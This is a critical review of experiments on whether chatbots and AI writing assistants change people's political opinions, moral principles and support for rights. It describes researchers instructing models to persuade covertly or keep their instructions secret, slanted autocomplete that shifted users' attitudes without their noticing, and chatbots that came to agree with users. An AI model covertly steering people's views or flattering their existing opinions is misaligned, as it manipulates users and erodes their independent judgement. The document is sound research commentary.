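In *Hidden Persuaders*, an early experiment, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 695 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone or which candidate to prefer. But the system prompt did instruct them to lead a "subjective comparison of Biden and Trump", to include "YOUR OWN SUBJECTIVE THOUGHTS" on the candidates' policies in every reply, and to keep this instruction secret. The experiment is often described as showing that chatbots sway voters unintentionally, but a chatbot doesn't have those instructions when an ordinary user asks it about tax policy.

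All three models favoured Biden. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after five exchanges with one of them, and Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. A control group of 240 people wrote about the candidates instead. Relative to this group, the conversations raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

The paper's best-known result, that Biden's lead grew from 0.7% to 4.6%, comes from the same conversations. It looks like a bigger effect because Potter and colleagues counted anyone above 50 as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a whole vote. Of the 695 people, 36 changed category, including 16 who moved from undecided to Biden. The growth in Biden's lead is also a before-and-after comparison that doesn't subtract the change in the control group.

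Even the smaller estimate is about as large as the effect of telling a chatbot to persuade. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues later that year, each chatbot told to persuade moved preferences between Trump and Kamala Harris by about 1.4 points out of 100. The two experiments used different candidates and models, so this doesn't show that instructions to persuade are useless. But they may add little when people already know the candidates well.

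### When the chatbot's position moved instead

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found almost no change in people's opinions. They assigned each of 266 participants one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some participants read a statement written by a language model, others debated a chatbot with its own opinion, and the rest debated a chatbot that also had personal information about them.

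Participants' opinions barely shifted, while the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. Both moved more with personal information. Turns in which a participant told a personal story were the most likely to change either position.

A chatbot that starts out disagreeing and ends up agreeing may not change people's opinions, but it could make those opinions seem better tested than they are. Jiang and colleagues warn that accommodating users in this way can reinforce their existing views and reduce the range of opinions they encounter.

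### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparisons between them can only suggest explanations.

| | Topic | Instructions on the model's view | Usual length | People per group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frantzi and colleagues | Feminism | None, or keep a stance | 10 minutes | 137 to 164 | Recorded own views |
| Hewitt and colleagues | 65 proposals | None | 10 minutes | About 3,000 and 1,000 | Chatted about travel |
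| Fisher and colleagues | Obscure policies, a budget | Radical left or right | 5 messages | 93 to 111 | Used a "neutral" model |
| Potter and colleagues | Biden and Trump | Voice its own thoughts | 5 exchanges | 230 to 240 | Wrote about the candidates |
| Jiang and colleagues | 50 controversial topics | Debate with an opinion | About 10 minutes or more | About 90, if split evenly | Read a statement |

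Sample size probably explains part of the disagreement. In the feminism experiment, changes of opinion with the no-stance model had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If they varied as much in the study by Jiang and colleagues, a comparison between two groups of 90 would have a margin of error of about ±0.44 points. An effect of 0.37 points would usually go undetected, but an effect of a full point, like that of the model supporting "not far enough", should have been detectable.

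An experiment's control group affects what it can find. Reading a statement also exposes people to a view, so comparing a chatbot with a statement measures only what conversation adds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message. If that held here, a conversation that shifted opinions by 0.37 points would shift them only about 0.1 points more than a statement would. The choice of control group can't fully explain Jiang and colleagues' result, though, because participants' opinions barely changed between their first and last answers.

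A "neutral" chatbot with its own leaning creates a similar problem. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, the liberal model seemed to have no effect on support for liberal policies because the neutral model had moved people too. In the feminism experiment, the effect of the model supporting "not far enough" falls from 0.96 to 0.59 points when it is compared with the no-stance model.

How firmly the model holds its position also seems to matter. The best evidence is the feminism experiment, which randomly assigned whether the model had a stance to keep. Instructing it to support "not far enough" more than doubled the effect. The chatbots that Jiang and colleagues studied gave way, so participants met less and less disagreement as the debate went on.

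A stronger leaning doesn't always have more influence. In the experiment by Potter and colleagues, Llama 3 favoured Biden most openly, but it raised his share among Trump supporters by only 0.8 points, compared with more than 3 points for each of the other two models. Some Trump supporters complained that the AI sounded like a Democrat. Llama 3 had the largest effect among undecided voters, about 7 points, but only 66 undecided voters took part across all three models.

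Conversation length explains little of the difference in results. Fisher and colleagues found clear effects after about five messages, while Jiang and colleagues found almost none after much longer debates. People could also choose how long to talk in some of these experiments, and none of the experiments randomly assigned conversation length.

Familiarity with the topic could explain only some of these results. Slanted answers clearly changed opinions of policies that people had never heard of, and moved attitudes to Biden and Trump by only about 2 points out of 100. But they moved attitudes to feminism, which is also familiar, by up to 9.6 points. None of these five experiments reports how a chatbot's leaning changed attitudes to immigration, gun laws or abortion, which are at least as familiar to Americans as feminism is to people in Britain.

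## Do an AI's writing suggestions change what people think?

Unlike a chatbot, a writing assistant puts its words into the user's sentences, so someone writing to a legislator about private gun sales may state a view before forming one. In experiments with deliberately slanted assistants, people's answers to a later survey also shifted towards the slant, about as much as they do after a conversation with a persuasive chatbot.

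### An experiment on social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 Americans reply to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. About 500 of them wrote alone. The rest wrote with an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant suggested text in grey after the cursor, and the writer could accept it word by word with the tab key or keep typing.

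The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good or, for a second group, why it is bad. The model's suggestions still tended to agree with writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

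Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and about one sentence in nine came entirely from the model. Even so, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

In the survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. That shift was 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant produced one of 0.19. If the three possible answers are scored as 0, 50 and 100, the larger shift is about 9 points, close to the average for persuasive chatbots in Britain. The essays shifted more than the survey answers did, by 0.5 standard deviations. Haste explains part of this difference, since the slant was strongest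 in the essays of people who finished quickly.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the study to ask participants what they had believed before the task, because they feared that asking earlier would commit people to their answers. These recollections also leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about equal, so the assistant probably changed how people remembered their old opinions as well as what they now thought. People who misremember in this way have little reason to suspect that their opinions have changed.

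Most people did not notice that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. The imbalance was noticed by 10% of those whose opinion the suggestions supported and 30% of those whose opinion they opposed. Even in the second group, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

### Testing, the death penalty and the right to vote

The researchers had chosen social media partly because few people have entrenched views on it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on more contested issues, with 2,582 people.

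In the first experiment, 1,485 people in three groups wrote about standardised tests in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group wrote alone. Another had a GPT-3.5 assistant that suggested text in favour of testing, about 24 words at a time. The third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones.

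Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a survey scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure". People who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone, which is a little under 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole shift. People can skim a list, whereas the assistant offered arguments one at a time, while the writer was deciding what to say next. That timing could have mattered, as could the act of accepting the suggested words, but the comparison doesn't show what made the difference.

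In the second experiment, 1,097 people each wrote about the death penalty, voting by people convicted of felonies (serious crimes), genetically modified organisms, or fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas from rock). The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned conservative or liberal depending on the subject. For example, when someone began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", it suggested text saying the punishment should be illegal because it violates the Constitution's Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment.

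This time the researchers measured a baseline weeks before the writing task, which made the early answers less likely to influence the later ones. The attitudes of writers who had the assistant moved from that baseline towards its position, while the control group's didn't move. Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because the assistant's side depended on the topic, not on each writer's first answer. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the shift appeared across all the topics.

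Two of those topics directly concern rights. The suggestion about the Eighth Amendment is a human-rights argument, but a person who comes to oppose executions because of it may only be applying a principle they already held.

About three-quarters of the people who were given the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. The main limitation of these results is that they come from overlapping teams, with four of the five people who wrote the 2023 paper also working on the 2026 one. A replication by another group would make the finding much more secure.

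### Why writing might change the writer's mind

The researchers started from self-persuasion, the idea that arguments people produce themselves influence them more than arguments they hear from others. Williams-Ceci described three versions of it to Dolan, which the letter about gun sales can illustrate. In cognitive dissonance, the writer may feel uncomfortable disagreeing with a letter they have just written and adjust their opinion to match it. In self-perception, a writer with no firm view may look at the letter and conclude that they must support background checks. In biased scanning, writing the letter may bring to mind reasons for one side, which are then the easiest to recall during the survey. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

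In the testing experiment, roughly 30% of the people who used the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes shifted too, which the first two versions don't easily explain. People chose whether to accept suggestions, so this comparison is weaker than the main one. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If that also held for testing, the people who accepted nothing were probably more opposed to tests from the start, which would have hidden a shift towards the assistant's view rather than created a false one.

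Williams-Ceci concludes that mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough to change what people think. That could be right, but a writer can reject a suggested sentence and still write about its subject. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by having 19 people write about social media with a slanted AI assistant, then interviewing them while replaying the session on screen.

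One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another accepted a general sentence about connecting people around the world, then felt the need to explain why they had said it and added a story from their own life. This is nearly a textbook case of self-persuasion, because the writer supplied the evidence for a claim the AI had made. Two people who disliked the suggestions argued against them, but they were still writing about the subject the assistant had raised.

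Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. The odds that a topic, such as loneliness or access to news, appeared in an essay were about four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. When the analysis counted only words that people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Part of this link must come from the essays influencing the suggestions, because an assistant that continues a sentence about loneliness will suggest more text about loneliness. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence that the suggestions affected what people wrote. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and people with the favourable one devoted more to global connections, friends and family.

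The suggestions also took time. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. If the same software had run for the control group, it would have shown suggestions for only 72 seconds, so assisted writers paused for longer, presumably to read. One recalled that after a critical suggestion, "I started thinking less about the pros."

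An explanation based on attention fits these findings best. On this account, the assistant's suggestions direct people's attention to certain considerations as they write, and people then elaborate on those considerations whether or not they accept the suggested words. This would explain why the attitudes of people who accepted no suggestions also shifted, and why reading a list beforehand had less effect. The explanation is very close to biased scanning, so it is better seen as a form of self-persuasion than as an alternative to it. However, Bhat and colleagues didn't test whether the people whose topics changed most were also those whose attitudes changed most, so direct evidence for the link is missing.

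Jakesch and colleagues also argue against the explanation that information from the assistant persuaded people. Good arguments should convince people gradually, they reason, but the essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. This is a weak test, because the assistant supplied some of the first sentence, and that text would have been slanted whatever the writer thought.

### Warnings, and a chart of the AI's values

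In the experiment on the death penalty and the other three subjects, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the AI's slant before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, though telling people should help if they are influenced because they don't notice the slant. Science News compares the warning to the small print under ChatGPT, which might suggest that it was too bland to work, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that participants learned the AI was going to be, or had been, biased.

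Warnings did reduce the shift in some experiments with chatbot conversations. Perhaps people find it easier to distrust a chatbot's claims than an essay they regard as their own. People who learn about the slant only afterwards also can't easily work out what they would have written without it. But the experiment may have missed a modest benefit from the warnings, because its 1,097 participants were divided among several groups.

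Another approach is to show people what values the AI expresses. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and displayed its answers as bar charts. They then had 149 people in India and the United States write two short texts with suggestions from the same model.

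The AI wrote 36.4% of the finished text when people didn't see the chart, and 23.8% when they saw it before writing and hadn't yet answered the questions themselves. Two other groups answered the questions first, and one of them saw its own answers beside the AI's. Their reliance on the AI fell less, and chance could explain the difference. The average reduction across all three groups was about 20%. Even the clearest result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated each person's two texts as if different people had written them.

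The values themselves may also not be what put people off. Participants wrote about topics such as a favourite food or a request for two weeks' leave, and most of the suggestions were unrelated to the values in the chart. The chart may instead have reminded people that the AI has a point of view, or encouraged them to sound like themselves.

Gao and colleagues measured how much of the AI's text people used, but not whether their attitudes changed. Text use is not a reliable measure of attitude change, because people in the testing experiment shifted their views without accepting any of the AI's words. A chart that halved the amount of borrowed text might therefore barely reduce the AI's influence on people's opinions.

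### Assistants without an assigned side

All the attitude shifts above came from assistants that researchers had told to take a side. People usually ask an ordinary assistant to put their own opinions into words, but the text it writes may still differ from what they think.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs on political issues, including immigration. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from each person's numerical rating, bullet points or full text. The researchers asked people to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

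Other participants, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the opinions of the people behind the AI-assisted ones as 4.5 points more extreme out of 100. Most writers said they wouldn't want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up experiment, telling people that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't lead them to edit more or to choose their own text more often.

If people come to believe what they have approved, assistants like these could push supporters and opponents of a policy further apart. Röttger and colleagues didn't measure writers' attitudes afterwards, so this remains a guess. The direction of the effect may also depend on how people use the AI. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that extensive use of a language model increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on the question by nearly 70%. Models may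 sharpen a writer's position when they are given it and hedge when they are given only the question.

AI-assisted text can also influence people who never used the assistant. Röttger and colleagues showed AI-assisted paragraphs to new readers, who were more persuaded when the AI had distorted the writer's opinion more.

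## Can an AI change people's moral principles or their support for human rights?

If an AI changes someone's moral principles, rather than their view of one policy, it could also affect their views on policies it never mentioned. Researchers tested this in two experiments, published in 2026, with two chatbots that reasoned from opposite principles. The deontological chatbot judged acts by moral rules and duties, such as a rule against killing, while the utilitarian one judged them by whether they produced the most welfare overall.

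After people discussed moral dilemmas with one of these chatbots, their answers moved towards its principle. In the second experiment, the researchers also linked the rule-based chatbot to lower support for nearly every policy on a list that included abortion, gun restrictions and torture. The evidence is much stronger for the dilemmas than for the policies.

### Separating two moral inclinations

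The researchers used ten scenarios, each in two versions. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020) describe a typical one in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*. A driver can't brake in time to avoid a young mother carrying a child, and swerving would mean hitting an old woman. Someone who follows a rule against harming people will reject swerving, while someone who counts the victims will accept it. This version is called incongruent because the two moral approaches lead to different choices. In the congruent version, a group of children stands in the old woman's place. Swerving would then both break the rule and do more harm, so someone using either approach will reject it.

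Responses to the incongruent version alone don't distinguish the two inclinations. A person who swerves might care a great deal about saving lives, or might just have few scruples about hurting people. Someone with few scruples will probably also accept some of the pointless harm in the congruent dilemmas.

Process dissociation, a method that psychologists first developed to study memory, turns the two sets of answers into two scores. It assumes that a person's utilitarian inclination decides the answer with probability U. When it doesn't, their deontological inclination makes them reject the harm with probability D. This gives two equations:

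share of harm rejected in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D

share of harm rejected in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, and D follows from it:

U = congruent share − incongruent share

D = incongruent share ÷ (1 − U)

The table shows how an imaginary person's scores might change.

| | Congruent harm rejected | Incongruent harm rejected | U | D |
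|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any chatbot | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| After the utilitarian chatbot | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| After the rule-based chatbot | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

D is 1 in the last row because she rejected all the pointless harm. D would still be 1 if she had rejected only one of the ten incongruent harms. If she had rejected none of them, U would be 1 and the formula for D would divide by zero, so the researchers had to exclude the few people who gave only utilitarian answers.

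A single answer can therefore change a person's D score a lot. Psychologists who tested the method on 1,010 people found that individual scores were unreliable, so it is safer to use group averages.

### The same dilemmas, three times

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, and judged it again. They exchanged about 50 messages with the chatbot, or two to three per dilemma. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The scores below appear to be standardised, so 0 is about average and 1 is one standard deviation above that.

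| Score | Chatbot | Before | During the session | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle by more than 0.8 standard deviations and had much less effect on the other score. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because the chatbot's principle didn't depend on a person's first answers.

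The researchers describe the later decline as slight, which is fair for the utilitarian scores. The difference between the two groups' utilitarian scores grew by 1.00 during the session, and 0.83 of this remained two weeks later. The difference in deontological scores grew by 0.88, but only 0.50 of this remained, a decline of more than two-fifths.

People judged the same dilemmas each time, so the persistence may not show the "deep internalization" that the researchers also infer from it. Someone who remembers concluding that the driver should swerve can give that answer again without having adopted a general principle. New dilemmas at the last stage would have been a better test. About a fifth of the 160 people who started also did not complete all three stages.

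### From dilemmas to policies

The second experiment split 274 Americans into three groups of roughly 90. One group discussed the dilemmas with a deontological chatbot, another discussed them with a utilitarian chatbot, and the control group judged them alone. Compared with the control group, people who used the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination and 0.75 lower on utilitarian inclination. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on deontological scores.

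Everyone then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The table gives estimates of how much the rule-based chatbot changed agreement through its effect on the deontological score.

| Proposed policy | Indirect effect, in scale points |
|---|---|
| Full freedom of choice on abortion | −0.52 |
| Mandatory vaccination | −0.44 |
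| Compulsory organ donation after death | −0.43 |
| Legal, regulated prostitution | −0.32 |
| All methods, including torture, for interrogating terrorists | −0.31 |
| Government surveillance of communications and public spaces | −0.29 |
| Compulsory military service | −0.24 |
| Legal euthanasia | −0.22 |
| A ban on most private gun ownership | −0.22 |
| Enforced quarantine | −0.22 |
| The death penalty | −0.20 |

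Only the death penalty estimate could easily be zero. When people were also asked how likely they were to vote for each policy, the estimates were clearly negative for all 11. But the 95% intervals for agreement ended within 0.03 points of zero for euthanasia, military service, guns and quarantine, so some of these results might not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of policies tested.

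The list has no consistent political direction. It includes proposals that American liberals tend to favour, such as the freedom to have an abortion and gun restrictions, and others that conservatives tend to favour, such as the death penalty. It also doesn't correspond to support for human rights. On these estimates, a chatbot that strengthens people's attachment to moral rules would make them less willing to allow torture and less willing to allow abortion.

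### Why an indirect effect isn't a difference between groups

The abortion estimate is equal to about 9 points on a 100-point scale, as large as the average effect of chatbots that argue openly for a policy. But it doesn't mean that people who used the rule-based chatbot rated abortion freedom half a point lower than the control group did. It comes from a mediation analysis, which multiplies two numbers:

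indirect effect = (effect of the chatbot on the deontological score) × (link between that score and the policy rating)

For abortion, the chatbot raised the deontology score by 0.63, so each one-unit increase in the score must have been associated with a drop of about 0.8 points in agreement. Random assignment makes the 0.63 trustworthy but not the 0.8, because the study randomized which chatbot people talked to, not how deontological they were.

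Religion could produce such a link. Earlier research found that religious people tend to have higher deontological scores, and many also oppose abortion. Suppose the chatbot raised everyone's score by 0.63 and changed nobody's view of abortion. Religious people would still have higher scores and lower ratings, so the link would be negative and so would the indirect effect. The analysis would then balance the books with a positive direct effect:

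total effect = direct effect + indirect effects through the two moral scores

In this imaginary case, the total effect is zero. The total effect is the difference between the average ratings in the chatbot group and the control group, and random assignment keeps confounding from biasing it. The paper's main text reports only indirect effects. The full mediation results are in supplementary tables, where any total effects the researchers calculated would appear. The figures for abortion, guns and torture therefore show how moral scores and policy views are related, but not that the chatbot changed anyone's view of those policies.

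Unreliable individual scores matter more for this link than for the group averages, because the link depends on who scores high and who scores low. But random errors usually weaken such a link, so they are a less serious problem than religion.

The researchers had predicted that the rule-based chatbot would lower support for all the policies. They reason that people who want above all to avoid doing wrong will prefer to leave the law alone, because enacting a policy feels like an act and keeping the old one doesn't. This is plausible, but a general tendency to say no would produce the same result. People raise their deontological score by calling harms "not appropriate", and the survey presented every policy as a new proposal, so anyone inclined to reject things would have a high score and give all 11 policies low ratings. If half the items had proposed repealing a law, the survey would have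 distinguished between the two explanations.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot influenced policy views by changing a general principle. The dilemmas that psychologists commonly use with this method include torturing someone to stop a bomb (described in *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*), aborting a pregnancy to save the mother (quoted in full in *Social class and moral judgment*), and a dilemma about vaccination policy. If the researchers used this standard set, participants had discussed torture, abortion and vaccination with the chatbot shortly before rating policies on them, and those discussions could have affected the ratings directly. The two largest estimates, for abortion and vaccination, are consistent with this explanation. The third largest, for organ donation, is not, because the standard set has no dilemma about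 it.

The utilitarian chatbot had no clear indirect effect on people's views of any policy. The researchers had predicted this too, because two people who want the best outcome can still disagree about what a gun ban would do.

### A chatbot that argued for leniency and for strictness

In a smaller experiment, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could make the same people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, they had 53 people at the University of Hong Kong rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work and a man loudly telling his wife that the dinner she had cooked tasted awful.

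After rating each act, participants spoke with a chatbot for five minutes and read its replies on a screen. For four of the acts, the researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on ByteDance's Doubao model, to push ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up without revealing its aim. For the other four, a chatbot made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs.

| | Before | Just after | 14 to 16 days later |
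|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The immediate shifts equal about 16 points out of 100 towards strictness and 6 towards leniency. But the chatbot always argued against the person's first answer, so regression to the mean would move ratings in the same direction as persuasion. This effect can't be seen in the small-talk row, which averages high and low first ratings together.

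Teng and colleagues addressed this problem by splitting the small-talk acts into those that people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Ratings in neither group changed detectably during the few-minute session, but ratings of the discussed acts did, so the immediate effect appears real.

The claim that the persuasion lasted, and even grew, is much weaker. By the follow-up, ratings of the small-talk acts that had been rated highly had fallen without any persuasion, as regression to the mean predicts. Ratings of comparable discussed acts stayed about the same, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that the persuasion persisted. But if the comparison ratings fall towards persuaded ratings that haven't moved, the difference between them shrinks. A better measure of lasting persuasion would be the change from the first rating to the last for discussed acts, minus the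 same change for small-talk acts that began equally high or low. Teng and colleagues don't report a test of that difference.

The experiment also provides less evidence about moral values than its title suggests. The chatbot's instructions suggested citing pressures on the wrongdoer when arguing for leniency, or irreversible harm when arguing for strictness. A participant who decides that the manager was under pressure has changed their view of that manager, but may still disapprove of nepotism as much as before. The chatbot had small and inconsistent effects on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved.

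Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of the influence. This evidence is rather indirect, because people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

### Transgender rights and the values people already hold

A chatbot can also try to increase support for a right by appealing to values people already hold. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 2,877 Americans in November 2024. Participants first answered a questionnaire about how much they care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half, chosen at random, then exchanged about six messages with GPT-4o, which had instructions to increase their support for transgender rights by appealing to the values they had ranked highest.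 For example, it might cite medical associations to someone who respects authority. The control group had no conversation.

The survey included three rights statements, one of which was "Transgender people deserve the same rights and protections as other Americans". These statements are the closest match to a human-rights item among the experiments with chatbots, though they concern only transgender people. The table gives the estimates that adjust most fully for dropout and for differences between the groups.

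| Outcome | Just after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the rights statements | 0.09 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition | 0.23 SD | 0.04 SD |
| Warmth towards transgender people, 0 to 100 | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |

Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects faded within a week. Their figures support this for warmth and willingness to act. The estimated effect on agreement with the rights statements didn't shrink, but it became less certain because only 1,155 people answered the second survey, compared with 2,681 for the first. The later effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.20 standard deviations, so the experiment doesn't establish whether it lasted.

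An effect of 0.09 standard deviations is also small, and dropout makes it less certain. In the first survey, 12.2% of people assigned to the chatbot dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Under the worst assumptions Crabtree and colleagues considered about the people who dropped out, the true effect could be negative for the rights statements, though it would still be positive for willingness to act.

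The chatbot didn't match people's values especially well. According to a second AI model's classification of the conversations, GPT-4o put the most weight on fairness in about nine out of ten, whatever the person cared about. It used both of a person's top two values in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%. People's warmth was about 4.8 points higher after conversations that used both than after those that used neither, adjusting for their earlier warmth and other characteristics. But the quality of the match wasn't random, and someone who talks openly about their values may be easier both to match and to persuade. The experiment had no generic chatbot for comparison, so it can't show that matching helped. Earlier work by Argyle and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues found little benefit from tailoring.

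Human canvassers are a more demanding comparison. Crabtree and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which short doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

### Refugees

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to seek asylum, and chatbots have changed people's willingness to help refugees. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of conversation with a neutral chat about daily life. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their support for refugees, such as their willingness to help and sense of responsibility, and their support for refugee policies.

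| Chatbot | UK: support for refugees | UK: policies | Kenya: support for refugees | Kenya: policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the person in a first-person role-play | +9.7 | +5.7 | +12.6 | +6.0 |
| Encouraged empathy | +3.6 | +2.5 | +5.6 | +5.7 |
| Interviewed the person about their own views | +2.9 | +1.0* | +5.5 | +0.9* |
| Corrected misconceptions with facts | +1.1* | +1.3* | +6.9 | +6.4 |

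*Chance could easily explain this difference.

There were 554 participants in the UK and 250 in Kenya, which hosts far more refugees than most countries. The role-play had the largest effect on support for refugees in both countries. In the UK, its effect was 7.5 points larger than that of a written flyer with arguments about refugees, so information alone doesn't explain the result.

Facts did surprisingly little in the UK, given how well they worked in the British experiments on policy. Perhaps people feel rebuked when a chatbot corrects their mistakes about refugees, but not when it gives them reasons for a policy. The study's design can't test this explanation.

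Demand effects are a particular worry with role-play, because someone who has just spent several minutes role-playing a refugee's story can easily tell what the researcher expects. A further UK experiment with 554 people found weaker effects two weeks later, of a size that chance alone would produce about 7% of the time.

Bashardoust and colleagues also report that people's general perceptions of refugees, including how threatening they seem, stayed stable. But in the UK, the role-play estimate for perceptions was +3.9 points with a standard error of 2.4, so the data fit an improvement of 8 points about as well as no improvement. It is therefore unclear whether people came to see refugees differently or only felt more obliged to help them.

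### Democratic norms, torture and free speech

Becoming friendlier towards political opponents doesn't seem to make people more attached to democratic rules. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans either write an essay or exchange arguments with an AI on subjects such as voting by mail. Some argued for their own view against the AI, which moved their opinions towards the other side and seems to have narrowed the gap between how they felt about the two parties.

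Their support for democratic norms nevertheless fell by about 0.35 standard deviations relative to people who wrote an essay for their own view. A ceiling on such a measure wouldn't by itself make one group fall further than another, though it could hide a gain. But the comparison is fragile because only 58 people wrote essays, and they were divided between arguing for and against their own view. Zhu and colleagues also measured political intolerance, the closest these experiments came to asking about free speech for opponents, and found little difference between the AI and the essays.

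The only evidence on torture here is the rule-based chatbot's indirect effect on support for harsh interrogation, and all the problems with that analysis still apply.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which people rated statements from the Universal Declaration before and after talking with an AI, so the direct effect on agreement with general human-rights statements is unknown. The results on transgender people and refugees suggest that a chatbot meant to raise support for a particular group's rights can do so, at least briefly. They don't show how a chatbot would affect agreement that everyone should be free from slavery or free to assemble, which most people already rate near the top of the scale.

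### Questions with room to move

An experiment on human rights could avoid the ceiling by asking about hard cases. The items below are illustrations, each with a 0-to-10 slider.

| Right | Question | Label at 0 | Label at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful assembly | If the legal group you dislike most asks to march through your town, the council should | Refuse | Give permission |
| Freedom from torture | If police believe a suspect has hidden a bomb, torturing him to find it would be | Wrong whatever the result | Right if it might save lives |
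| Asylum | People who cross the border illegally and then ask for asylum should be | Sent back at once | Allowed to stay until a judge decides |
| Property | If police seize cash from a suspect whom nobody ever charges, they should | Return all of it | Keep all of it |
| Liberty | The government should be able to hold a terrorism suspect without charge | For a day at most | For as long as it thinks necessary |
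| Free speech | A teacher who mocks your deepest beliefs online, outside work, should | Lose the job | Keep the job |

A higher number favours the right on three of these sliders and the restriction on the other three. A person who always marks high numbers, or who rejects whatever the survey proposes, would therefore not appear to support or oppose human rights.

Researchers would have to test the wording first. Teng and colleagues had 42 people rate 80 immoral acts, then kept eight with ratings near the average so that a chatbot could move answers either way. For rights, it would help to check the whole distribution of ratings as well as the average.

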